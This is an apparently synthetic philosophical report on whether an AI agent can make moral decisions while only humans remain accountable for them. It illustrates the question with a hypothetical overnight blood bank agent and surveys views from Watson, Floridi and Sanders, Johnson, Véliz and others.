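# Separating an AI System's Moral Decision Making from Its Moral Accountability

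## What moral decision making and accountability are

AI systems now take many actions that help or harm people, and some of these call for moral judgment, as when two patients have a claim to the same thing they need and no rule settles who gets it. A person who makes such a decision normally also answers for it. One proposal is to split these jobs between AI systems and humans. The AI system would make the moral decision, and make it well, but only humans would be accountable for it, which means explaining it to the people affected, taking the blame if it was wrong, and repairing the harm. This report calls that arrangement "separation". Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is coherent, whether it is fair to the humans held accountable, and what it would require of the system.

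Suppose an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools without a person approving each step) manages a regional blood bank overnight. A hospital asks for the last four units, which a surgical team has reserved for a planned operation. The agent tries to reach the duty doctor, who has authority over the stock, but gets no answer. Whatever the agent does next, including nothing, someone may be worse off.

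A human night manager who made the decision would also have to explain it in the morning. The traditional idea of a moral agent assumes that the same being does both. Brey (2014), a philosopher of technology, describes such agents as beings who know right from wrong, choose freely on their considered judgment, and can bear moral responsibility for what they do. He thinks that future robots may deliberate about morality much as people do and still lack other features of human agents. Separating moral decision making from accountability depends on something like that possibility.

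### Three senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several different relations between a person and an act, and some of them are not moral. "The duty doctor is responsible for the stock" describes a job. "She is responsible for the explosion" may mean only that she flipped the switch that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses the switch example to show that a person can cause a harm without deserving blame for it, since she may have had no reason to expect an explosion.

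The standard division of moral responsibility comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, who in 1996 described its two "faces", attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it comes from her own values and so shows where she stands. Judgments that an act was cruel or generous concern attributability. Accountability involves other people, who demand certain conduct of her and respond adversely when she falls short. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, condenses Watson's test for accountability to whether others can fairly sanction her for the act.

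Someone can make a moral decision without being accountable for it, if holding them accountable would be unfair. The philosopher Susan Wolf invented a character called JoJo, whose father, an evil dictator, raised him to be the same kind of tyrant. JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects and is happy to be the man he is. The cruelty is plainly his own, but his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong, so Wolf argues that holding him responsible may be unfair. Many philosophers have followed her in treating moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, as a condition of full responsibility, though others reject the condition and would blame JoJo.

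Wolf exempts JoJo from responsibility because he is morally incompetent. Separating moral decision making from accountability would mean exempting a well-trained blood bank agent even though its training had made it morally competent. Wolf's argument therefore doesn't support exempting the agent, and the exemption needs some other ground. Critics of machine responsibility have offered several, for instance that a computer cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

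Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third sense, answerability. Someone is answerable for an act when it makes sense to ask her for the reasons she took to justify it. A review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes the resulting scheme, in which attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgment, and accountability her regard for others. A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. Shoemaker's example of attributability without answerability is the mother of a serial killer who cannot stop caring for her son, although she judges him worthless. Her love reflects on who she is, but he thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it.

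Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, doubts his example of the mother. She argues that such a mother can usually point to reasons, such as a shared history and past kindnesses, even if they are poor ones on balance. Smith argues more broadly that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that what Shoemaker calls accountability is answerability for breaking an obligation to others.

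This disagreement matters for the blood bank. If Shoemaker is right, people could properly ask the agent to justify releasing the units even if no one could properly blame it, because blame has stricter conditions. On Smith's view, an agent that was answerable for sending blood to the wrong patient would already be open to moral criticism for it. But Smith ties answerability to acts that reflect the agent's own evaluative judgments. She points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, never for a justification. An engineer who reads the agent's log to find out why it released the units may also be seeking only an explanation, even if the log reads like a defence.

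Accountability also requires someone to be accountable to. Watson described responsibility as a three-place relation in which a person is responsible to others for something, and *Holding others responsible* starts from this description. *Follow the Norm* (2026) uses a similar definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which whoever acted must explain and justify what they did to a forum that may question the account and judge it. For the blood bank, the forum might be a hospital inquiry, a regulator, or the family of the patient who went without. From here on, the accountable party is whoever these people can rightly call to answer, blame, sanction, or require to repair the harm.

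### Moral and legal accountability

Legal liability typically requires fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions for fault. The act must have caused the harm. It must also have made harm inappropriately likely, through intention or negligence. Finally, the harm that occurred must be of the sort that the act made likely.

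"Typically" leaves room for exceptions. An employer may have to pay for a worker's negligence without having done anything wrong, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it took every care to avoid. The law can therefore require payment even when nobody deserves blame. It can also fail to cover people who do deserve blame. For example, a director who knew that the duty doctor often slept through calls and did nothing about it may have broken no statute. A legislature could usefully decide who pays when a blood bank's agent errs, but that would leave open whether the person paying had done anything to answer for morally.

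*Moral and Criminal Responsibility* separates answerability from liability and treats answerability as working in much the same way in morals and in law. Someone who has to answer for an action will not necessarily be condemned for it, since the answer may be a good one, and those who demand it must be ready to listen.

### What makes someone responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal contribution to the outcome, knowledge of the act's possible consequences, and freedom from outside compulsion in acting. Computers complicate all three, even when nobody suggests that the computer is a moral agent.

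The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports, and found it hard to blame any single person because too many people had contributed causally. Knowledge was also lacking, since one operator had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Computers can also limit people's freedom to act. Some governments now issue decisions on student loans, benefits and speeding tickets largely by computer, and the official whom a citizen meets can do little to change the result because the managers and computer experts who turned the policy into code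 now hold the discretion.

Each of the people around the blood bank meets some of the conditions to some degree. The duty doctor did not release the units and did not know that anyone had asked for them, though she may have chosen to be hard to reach. The developers shaped how the agent behaves, but they did so months earlier, without knowing about these two patients. The director of the blood bank decided to run it unattended and could foresee a night like this, but did not foresee what the agent would do. If nobody meets the conditions well enough, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to answer but no one qualifies.

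The blood bank agent clearly makes a causal contribution. It also has the relevant information (the stock, the request, the reservation), though philosophers dispute whether holding and processing information amounts to knowing or understanding anything. Freedom is the hardest condition to apply, partly because there is little agreement on which capacities make humans free. The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. Engineers use it for a system that can carry out complex tasks for long periods with no human in the loop, while in moral philosophy it means acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives. The agent is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but that doesn't settle whether it is autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

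### What kind of moral decider the agent is

Suppose the programmers had given the blood bank only a software lock that never releases reserved units. On most nights the lock would produce acceptable results. That is moral performance, which depends only on outputs, regardless of what produces them. Ethical competence also requires noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, and acting on it, reliably and for suitable reasons.

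James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew up the best-known scale for such differences in 2006 and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007). At the bottom are mere ethical impact agents, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Next are implicit ethical agents, which have ethical considerations built into their design, such as cash machines that must pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn a pilot when the plane is near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many situations and, when principles conflict, work out a resolution that fits the facts. A full ethical agent makes such judgments and also has the features we usually ascribe to people, including consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about things) and free will.

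The software lock is an implicit ethical agent. It would hold the units for an operation that could wait until Thursday while a patient bled to death. The agent in the example must consider how urgent the request is, whether the surgeons can postpone, when fresh supplies will arrive, and whether it is entitled to break a reservation without the doctor. If it can do this, it is an explicit ethical agent, though nothing in the example makes it a full one.

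Moor's criterion for explicit agents is conduct. Such an agent has general principles, "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. He accepted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. This criterion makes the category easy to apply to language models, which can readily write out the considerations on each side of a case like this one. It also means that classifying the agent as explicit does not show that its reasons are suitable, or that the reasons it wrote led to its decision. Moor proposed to test competence empirically, by comparing a machine's decisions with human judgments or, better in his view, by assessing the justifications it offers.

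Moor distinguished a robot's competence to make a decision from its permission to make it. A robot might be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should eat next, but she would still be entitled to decide for herself. By contrast, he imagined robots distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human relief effort had been incompetent and machines might do triage more fairly. The blood bank resembles this second case. Moor also recognized that people would worry about being unable to hold such a robot ethically responsible. He answered that if the robot lacks full agency, people should hold it causally responsible and repair it.

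Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the idea that there are grades of ethical agent and argues that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all. If so, the blood bank's software decides nothing, and the people who built it and set it running made whatever moral decision there was. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps in the more recent literature. One would grant moral agency to any system with a sufficiently complex functional organisation, while the other withholds it from current systems because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the sceptical side, arguing that people can judge a language model's outputs by moral standards but that the model cannot commit itself to anything in the way responsibility requires. This comes close to describing a system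 that makes moral decisions without being accountable for them, although a sceptic of this sort may also deny that the model decides anything.

### A trap in the word "accountable"

Some of the most cited work in this field uses these terms the other way round. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) hold that artificial agents can be "accountable" but not "responsible". By "accountable" they mean roughly that the agent is the source of a good or evil act and that people may correct, modify or delete it. A reader who applies that usage to separation will take it to mean the reverse. Computer scientists still use the term loosely. For example, *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) includes answerability and proper record keeping in logs among the norms of an accountability relationship that designers might model formally for software agents.

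Besides careless wording, this reflects a long disagreement among philosophers about what blame is for. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking about "the correct point of application of the motive", that is, who must be rewarded or punished for things to go better. On that view, if retraining the blood bank agent is what prevents another failure, the agent seems a fair candidate for responsibility. R. Jay Wallace objected that views of this kind leave out the attitudes involved in blame, which are directed at an individual for a past wrong. Retraining a model changes its future behavior but does not give the dead patient's family anyone to resent, or anyone who owes them an apology. Accountability in Watson's sense includes those attitudes, so a system is not accountable just because engineers can correct it.

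### Three claims

Separation amounts to three claims about a system like the blood bank agent:

1. The system can make moral decisions well.
2. The system need not be accountable for them.
3. Human beings can be accountable for all of them.

Any one of these claims could be false while the other two hold. The agent might be bad at the work and ship the reserved units because it never weighed the reservation. The director who put it on night duty untested could still answer for what followed, and nobody would need to blame the software. Or the agent might decide as well as the best night manager, with the director ready to answer, but be competent enough that it is accountable too. Finally, the agent might decide well on nearly every night and not be a fit target for blame, but when it did go wrong, no human would have had enough control or knowledge to answer for the result.

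If an AI system cannot be held accountable, it does not follow that some person must be. No one is accountable for a storm that floods a blood bank, for example. *Asymmetric Communication* endorses the view that accountability cannot shift to machines, but accepting this view does not show that any human is accountable.

The claims are logically separate, but evidence for one can weaken another. Training that helps the agent better understand why the reservation matters supports the claim that it can decide well, but also gives critics a reason to say it should answer for itself. Letting it act at night without approval makes the most of its competence but weakens the control that the director's accountability depends on.

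## The case for separating decision from accountability

When a decision at a blood bank causes harm, an inquiry could ask what made the decision and who deserves blame for it. People usually give the same answer to both questions. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, of Oxford's Information Ethics Group, made the best-known argument that the answers can differ. Their paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* tries to separate an agent's morality from its responsibility.

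### Moral agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent has no answer until someone specifies which of its features count. They call these features observables, and a set of them a level of abstraction. In their example, three people discuss an object that is probably a car. A collector says that it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner, a hobbyist says that the engine is not the original, and an economist says that the spare parts are expensive. Each speaker describes the object at a different level of abstraction. Alan Turing treated "thinking" in this way when he chose a typed conversation as the setting before asking what a machine would have to do in it. In Floridi and Sanders's view, the choice of level is not arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

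At a suitable level, a system counts as an agent if it has three properties:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside stimulus. This is a weaker requirement than either the engineers' or the moral philosophers' sense of the word.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Their clearest illustration is Donald Michie's 1961 device, which learns noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game, filled with coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss he removes the beads he drew, and after a draw or a win he adds more of the same colours. Someone who watches a single game sees interactivity and autonomy but no learning. Over a long tournament, an observer sees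 the device stop losing, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level the device is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

The blood bank agent is interactive because it takes requests and sends out units. It is autonomous if it reorders its priorities between requests. It is adaptive if it keeps notes from one night to the next and learns, say, that one hospital marks everything as urgent. The hospital staff see only requests and answers, so at their level they are dealing with an agent. An engineer who can read the notes and the program may see a fixed procedure working on a longer input, much like the opened matchboxes. Floridi and Sanders think the outside view is appropriate for software whose users cannot inspect its code. But an inquiry into a death would have the engineer's records as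 well as the hospital's, and there seems to be little reason to ignore the engineer's.

Floridi and Sanders count any agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents on a hospital ward, H and W, which both respond to patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods from experience. H kills a patient and W cures another. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but an observer limited to these facts cannot tell which is which. They argue that if the human is a moral agent, judged on these facts alone, then so is the machine.

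A critic may object that the machine has no goals, beliefs, wishes or freedom. Defenders of the separation reply that an observer could take goal-directed behaviour into account and still be unable to tell the machine from a human. They add that beliefs and wishes are hard to verify from outside in anyone, and that they bear on whether an agent is responsible for an act, not on whether it is the source of the act. On freedom, they think it is enough that the machine could have acted differently if it had chosen differently.

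Floridi and Sanders then define a good agent by its conduct. Someone chooses a function *f* that turns the observables into a single number, and sets a tolerance *T*. The agent is morally good if *f* ≤ *T* at all times, and evil if some action takes *f* above *T*. For an email filter, *f* might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a future hospital thermostat, it might be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For the blood bank, it could be the share of releases a panel of transfusion doctors would have reversed, with a tolerance of one in a thousand.

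People use ethical judgment to set the tolerance, so they keep control of the standard even when they no longer make the decisions. But the test measures only moral performance, so even the software lock might pass it for months. A rate is also a poor guide to a single decision. An agent that has made one bad release in two thousand is still good by this definition, even though a patient died because of that release.

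### Dogs, children and repair

The objection Floridi and Sanders take most seriously is that software cannot be a moral agent because praising or blaming it would be ridiculous. They agree that it would be ridiculous but deny that this rules out moral agency. Search-and-rescue dogs help save lives, and people praise and reward them for it, but to the dogs the search is a game, and they are not morally responsible for what they do. Parents judge a small child's behaviour in moral terms years before the child can answer for it. Oedipus tried not to kill his father but killed him anyway, so he is the source of an evil for which he does not deserve blame. In all these cases, people can identify the source of a good or bad act without holding that source responsible.

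The examples show that the two questions can have different answers, but they show less about moral decisions. A search dog follows a scent and does not weigh one buried person's claim against another's. Oedipus was a full moral agent who lacked a crucial fact. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also disputes the comparison between a trained service dog and an intelligent machine, arguing that only the dog can be a point of responsibility within a network of moral agents. If so, dogs are not a clear example of acting morally without any responsibility.

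Instead of blame, Floridi and Sanders propose increasingly severe measures. People can monitor and modify a harmful agent, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already treat infected files in roughly this way. Floridi and Sanders say these measures no more punish the agent than raising a river's banks punishes the river. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, adopted a code of ethics for its human members in 1992. Floridi and Sanders think fifteen of its sixteen rules of ethical conduct make sense for artificial agents and could go into their specifications.

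So after a bad release, the blood bank's engineers would study the log and retrain the agent. If it kept making such releases, they would disconnect it from the stock system and eventually delete it. The last patient's family would still want an explanation, and Floridi and Sanders do not say who should give it. They consider it outdated to assume that we can always find a human who is accountable for what software does, because large teams build it from parts of uncertain origin and it may change through learning. They count it as an advantage of their theory that people can stop looking for the responsible individual when a machine is the source of a harm. Their argument therefore supports not holding the agent accountable, without showing that any human is accountable instead.

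### Acting for moral reasons

Floridi and Sanders require only that an agent's acts can do good or harm. The philosopher Mark Rowlands sets a stricter condition that still doesn't require responsibility. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (2012), he defines a moral subject as one that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations, and argues that animals can meet this definition. One of his examples is a dog in Chile that wove through highway traffic to drag an injured dog to safety.

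*Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) reconstructs Rowlands's argument about a dog that rescues another dog. The rescuer's distress has moral content because it is fitting only if a moral claim is true, roughly that the other dog's suffering is bad. The rescuer cannot form that thought, but its emotion tracks the claim and moves it to act, so it acts for a moral reason. It is still not responsible, because Rowlands ties responsibility to understanding what one is doing, the likely consequences, and how to evaluate them. In *Animal Morality*, an online interview with IAI, Rowlands calls the medieval practice of putting animals on trial silly.

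Philosophers in Kant's tradition object that a motive is moral only if the agent who has it can scrutinize it and so control it. Rowlands replies that this leads to a regress. If a motive needs scrutiny to be controlled, the scrutiny would seem to need controlling too.

His argument comes closer than the search dog example to what the case for separation requires, since ethical competence means acting on moral considerations for suitable reasons. But it does not apply directly to the blood bank, because it depends on emotion and it is doubtful that the agent feels anything for the patient. A defender of separation would have to find a substitute for emotion, perhaps a trained sensitivity to need and urgency that reliably tracks what matters morally.

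The grounds for exempting animals are a bigger problem. The dog is exempt because it understands so little, whereas the blood bank agent can write out the likely consequences of each choice and compare them. Better training would bring it closer, at least outwardly, to the understanding that Rowlands requires for responsibility. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, instead exempts animals because they select among their motives unconsciously and are not aware of their reasons as reasons. That would be awkward to say of a system that writes out its reasons, though this doesn't prove that it is aware of anything.

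Delon doubts that the exemption is secure even for dogs. He tests it against Quality of Will, a prominent theory on which people are responsible for acts that express good will, ill will or indifference. On the version he uses, good will requires only a response to what is in fact morally important, so Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for helping Jim escape from slavery even though Huck believes he is doing wrong. If a dog responds to another dog's suffering in this way, the theory implies that the dog is responsible too. Anyone who denies this has to explain "acting for moral reasons" in some weaker sense. Ring similarly objects in *The Moral Agency of Animals* that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them.

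A defender of separation faces the same difficulty with the blood bank agent. The defender could say, in a reply Delon considers for animals, that responsibility takes several forms, so the decision to release the units might be attributable to the agent without the agent being accountable for it. On Watson's account, accountability also depends on whether others can fairly sanction the agent, and responding well to moral reasons may not be enough to make a sanction fair or even possible. The agent would then be exempt because it lacks something else, such as the capacity to suffer. This seems to be the defender's best ground for the exemption, since training the agent to make better moral decisions would not by itself undermine it.

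### Legal duties without legal personhood

Some lawyers similarly want to separate duties from personhood. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those it imposes on people, and require designers to build agents that obey them. Current law addresses its commands to humans. It regulates companies through the people who act for them, and it does not treat an animal's act as a violation. A New York court remarked in 2014 that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the proposal's main innovation as legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that an agent would have duties without a person's full rights.

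Much of the earlier scholarship assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is out of date, since AI systems can now read laws and reason about them. They also argue that making developers, deployers and users liable for an agent's acts may not be enough, because liability is a weak safeguard where officials have legal immunity, and AI agents in government might be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. They call agents that would follow such orders "AI henchmen" and want agents that refuse them.

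Suppose a regulation forbids releasing blood without a compatibility check, and the director orders the agent to skip the check. Under current law, only a person or an organisation could break the regulation. Under the proposal, the agent would have its own duty not to release the blood, and a well-designed agent would refuse the order. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these duties as a complement to human liability, so the director could still be liable.

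The proposal shows how an agent could have duties without the standing of a person. It may not keep accountability entirely with humans, though, since Hernandez Delgado takes it to mean that agents too would be accountable in law. It also leaves many moral questions open. If the law permits the blood bank agent either to release the reserved units or to keep them, the agent needs some other basis for deciding which patient should have them. The idea is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their ideas without trying to state a consensus.

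### Refusing machines moral agency

Other writers keep accountability with people by denying that machines are moral agents. Deborah Johnson took this position in *Computer systems* (2006). She starts from a standard account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act together cause an outward event that affects someone it can help or harm. Computers cause outward events that help and harm people, but she argues that they have no mental states, and in particular no intention to act that comes from freedom.

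Some computer systems are unpredictable, which a critic might see as a kind of freedom. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the morally relevant way. That is a good reason to withhold judgment, but it does not establish her stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

Johnson nevertheless calls computers "moral entities" rather than morally neutral objects, because designers deliberately build them to behave in certain ways and users deliberately put them to work. When a landmine kills a child years after a battle, neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

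Johnson then imagines a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns better ways to break into them. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it does this. Johnson thinks their ignorance makes no difference, because creating and using such a program is itself risky behaviour. She would say that the blood bank's software, its developers and the director who deployed it each contributed to the decision, and that a moral evaluation should cover all three.

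The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended a related position in 2018. She argued that whether machines become moral agents depends on what people choose to build and how they choose to treat it, and that people should choose not to make machines moral agents.

In practice, Johnson agrees with Floridi and Sanders about much of what to do with the software. Both sides would judge its behaviour morally without blaming it, and both could support setting ethical requirements for its design and repairing it when it fails to meet them. The blood bank's director could switch from one theory to the other without changing the agent's specification.

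In an inquiry, Floridi and Sanders would sometimes stop looking for a source once they reached the software, whereas Johnson would always go on to the people who designed and used it. She thinks calling computers independent moral agents is dangerous because it disconnects their behaviour from human behaviour and encourages people to believe that technology follows its own course and that they cannot control it.

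### Is "moral agent" an empty label?

In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues object to calling machines moral agents. They argue that the term is empty once it is disconnected from responsibility, and that using it excuses the responsible party too soon.

The charge of emptiness has some force against Floridi and Sanders's definition. By their criteria, an email filter that learns its owner's preferences is a moral agent, because people value their email and the filter can lose it. The owner learns little from hearing the filter called a moral agent. But a defender of separation can drop the term "moral agent" and speak only of ethical competence, which still distinguishes a good agent from the software lock. The director needs to know which kind of system she is putting on duty, whether or not anyone could blame it.

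The worry about excuses needs a different reply. Suppose the inquiry finds that the agent overrated the urgency of a request. The engineers retrain it, and nobody asks why the director had only one doctor on call. Fritz and colleagues fear this kind of outcome, but the finding doesn't justify it. A hospital that traces a mistake to a junior doctor can still ask who left her alone on the ward. People with something to lose may still treat the finding as a reason to stop asking, and it doesn't help that Floridi and Sanders welcome an end to the search for a responsible individual. A defender of separation should reject that part of their theory and insist that identifying the agent as the source of a mistake is never enough to end an inquiry.

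A defender of separation will then need a reason to hold humans accountable, and she can borrow one from Johnson. The designer and user of the worm-planting program took a risk by creating and using something whose effects they could not foresee. They would have taken the same risk if the program had been making its own decisions. The defender can therefore accept that the blood bank agent makes moral decisions and still require the director to answer for deploying it. But answering for the risk of deploying the agent may not be the same as answering for its choice between two patients.

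## The case that decision and accountability are inseparable

Separation requires a system that makes moral decisions well without being accountable for them. Two groups of philosophers think that no such system could exist. The first group is sure that AI systems cannot be accountable, and concludes that they cannot make moral decisions either. The second expects AI systems to make moral decisions well, and concludes that they will then be accountable. To answer either group, a defender of separation has to reject the belief they share.

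### No accountability, no moral decisions

The sceptics about machines reason roughly as follows:

1. To make a moral decision is to act for moral reasons.
2. Anything that can act for moral reasons is accountable for what it does.
3. AI systems cannot be accountable.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot make moral decisions.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, bases most of this argument on sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically and behaviorally identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines "moral zombies", which give to charity and protect the vulnerable, or betray and injure people, without feeling empathy or guilt. She argues that they could not be moral agents, and that algorithms already resemble them in some of their behavior.

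Suppose someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason. She argues that a being that feels nothing cannot care about anything, so an AI system's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Without caring, the system cannot act for moral reasons. It cannot be accountable either, since locking up a robot that does not value its freedom would only be a show. The lack of sentience therefore explains both why the system cannot act morally and why nobody can properly blame it.

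Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. That is a reasonable default, but it makes premise 3 provisional. She allows that a future machine might have desires and values of its own, perhaps if it had a body.

The step from feeling to valuing is more contentious. Véliz agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Kant's followers deny this, since they think a person can do her duty because she recognises it as her duty, whatever she feels. Véliz points to psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse, and cites evidence that those who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But this evidence comes from humans, who normally learn morality through emotion. It doesn't show whether something built differently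 could learn to respond to moral considerations in another way.

In 2021 Véliz could also point to things algorithms could not do. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. An algorithm that finds poor people to enrol in nearly worthless degree courses cannot wonder whether this is wrong, or quit. Language models have weakened these examples. If a surgeon tells the blood bank agent that the planned operation can wait until Thursday, the agent can take this into account and release the units, and models now often refuse tasks on ethical grounds. Véliz could reply that the surgeon's message is still only an input to a system that cares about nothing, but then her case would depend entirely on sentience and no longer on anything the system fails to do.

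### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser discussed the idea behind premise 1 while writing about autonomous weapons. They doubted that anyone could reduce moral judgment to rules a machine could follow. But they objected even to a weapon that never made a moral mistake. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by any moral reason, and to a racist who enlists in order to kill people he hates but shoots only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he did only what a good soldier would do.

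On one account of acting for a reason, the agent must have something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act. On another, the consideration must strike the agent as salient when it thinks about the act. Purves and his colleagues held that AI systems have neither attitude. On their view, the blood bank agent would have neither, however sensibly it distributed the units.

They held that their objection always counts against autonomous weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accepted that landmines able to tell combatants from civilians would be an improvement in that respect. Such mines would still face an objection that does not apply to ordinary mines, which do not choose whom to kill.

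Purves and his colleagues allow that a machine with no moral reasons of its own might choose better than people do. They deny only that it would choose for the right reasons. This objection still matters to a defender of separation, because ethical competence includes acting for suitable reasons. She could reply that the blood bank agent's reasons are suitable if the patient's need drives the decision, so that the agent would decide differently if the need were less. Véliz would say that the need causes the decision but is not a reason for the agent. Experiments on the agent's behaviour would not settle this, since both sides could agree about everything it does.

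### Obligations and demands

Stephen Darwall's 2006 argument that moral obligation implies accountability to others supports Premise 2. In his view, someone is morally obliged to do something only if other people have the authority to demand it of her and to blame her if she fails without an excuse. His best-known example is a man standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone nearby a reason to help. You could also demand that he get off because he has no right to be there. The demand gives him a reason only because you have the authority to make it and he is accountable to you. For Darwall, only someone who can recognise such authority and hold himself to the demand can have moral obligations.

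If Darwall is right and nobody can hold the blood bank agent accountable, the agent has no obligations, so it violates no duty of its own when it sends the units to the wrong patient. But it may still be able to work out who should have them, much as software can calculate a woman's income tax without owing any tax itself. The hospital and the director have obligations to both patients, and the agent could decide how to meet those obligations. It could also respond to the patients' pain and need, which on Darwall's account can be reasons for anyone to help, whether or not somebody has the authority to demand it.

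### What the sceptics rule out

Much of this dispute is over the term "moral agent". Véliz writes in her conclusion that algorithms "make moral decisions as human beings would", by determining who gets which benefits and penalties, but she denies that they are moral agents when they do so. She also rejects Floridi and Sanders's attempt to identify moral agents without evaluating them as responsible, because in her view to be a moral agent is to be responsible for one's moral actions. A defender of separation can again give up the term and speak only of ethical competence.

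But Véliz also says that no system without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately, which would mean that all of Moor's explicit ethical agents have to be full ethical agents. She argues that a system that feels nothing can only pursue proxies for what matters. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would eventually meet a case that nobody had foreseen.

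This would rule out competent decisions, but it is a prediction that tests of moral reasoning can check. It also fits software that follows explicit instructions better than it fits language models, which learn from a wide range of human writing and handle the vaccination example correctly. Language models may still pursue proxies that are harder to spot.

### Good enough to be responsible

Philosophers who expect machines to become accountable reason from competence:

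1. Anything that can make moral judgments and act on them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices is fit to bear responsibility.
2. A system that makes moral decisions well enough can do all of this.
3. Therefore a system that makes moral decisions well enough is fit to bear responsibility.

The conditions in premise 1 come from List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). List treats them as necessary and sufficient, perhaps after some fine-tuning. Earlier writers set different tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that people could hold a computer morally responsible if it was a higher-order intentional system. An intentional system is one whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and a higher-order one also has beliefs about its own beliefs and desires. He thought many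 computers of the time were intentional systems but lacked this ability to reflect. His example of a machine with the ability was HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

John Sullins proposed in 2006 that a robot is a moral agent if nobody directly controls it, its behaviour appears intentional, and it fills a social role in which it seems to understand its duties to others. A robot that could do all of a human nurse's work with that kind of understanding would be a full moral agent.

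The blood bank agent does well on both tests. It works all night without direct control, the hospital staff find it natural to say that it wants to conserve stock, and it can write a good account of what it owes to patients and surgeons. It can also write that it gave too much weight to the word "urgent", and correct itself. But these tests depend heavily on how well a description fits the agent's behaviour. A system trained on human writing may write what a conscientious night manager would, whether or not it understands her duties as she does.

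John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of reasons-responsiveness bases moral responsibility for an act on the process that produced it. In other circumstances, that process must recognise good reasons to act differently, including moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. It must also be capable of acting on such reasons. Someone with an irresistible compulsion fails this test because no reason would have stopped him.

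Engineers could apply the test to the blood bank agent more thoroughly than anyone could to a person. They could rerun the same night a thousand times and change one fact each time, such as whether the surgery can wait, whether the request is a mistake, or whether fresh supplies are an hour away. If the agent's decisions changed as they should, it would be responsive to reasons in at least the behavioural sense.

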